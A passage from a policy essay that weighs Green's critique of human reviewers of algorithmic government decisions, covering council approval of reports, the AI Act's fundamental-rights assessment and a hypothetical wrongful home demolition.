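Much of Green's evidence against reviewers concerns accuracy and fairness, but an official's review can lower accuracy and still be worthwhile if it prevents enough wrongful demolitions. Green lets the meaning of "improvement" depend on the decision, so the council could count a destroyed home as far worse than a delayed clearance. A harder problem is that councillors can also approve a report without reading it. Public debate makes this easier to notice, but their vote needs the same scrutiny as the official's approval.

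The AI Act includes a weaker version of the first stage. Before using most high-risk systems, public bodies must assess how the systems will affect fundamental rights and describe how people will oversee them. They don't have to obtain public approval or show that the oversight works.

Councillors conducting an institutional review also can't foresee every case. They might approve the model after excellent tests without considering a case like the farm workers' house. Green doesn't propose removing human oversight, and the family would still need someone who can hear about their case and stop the crew.
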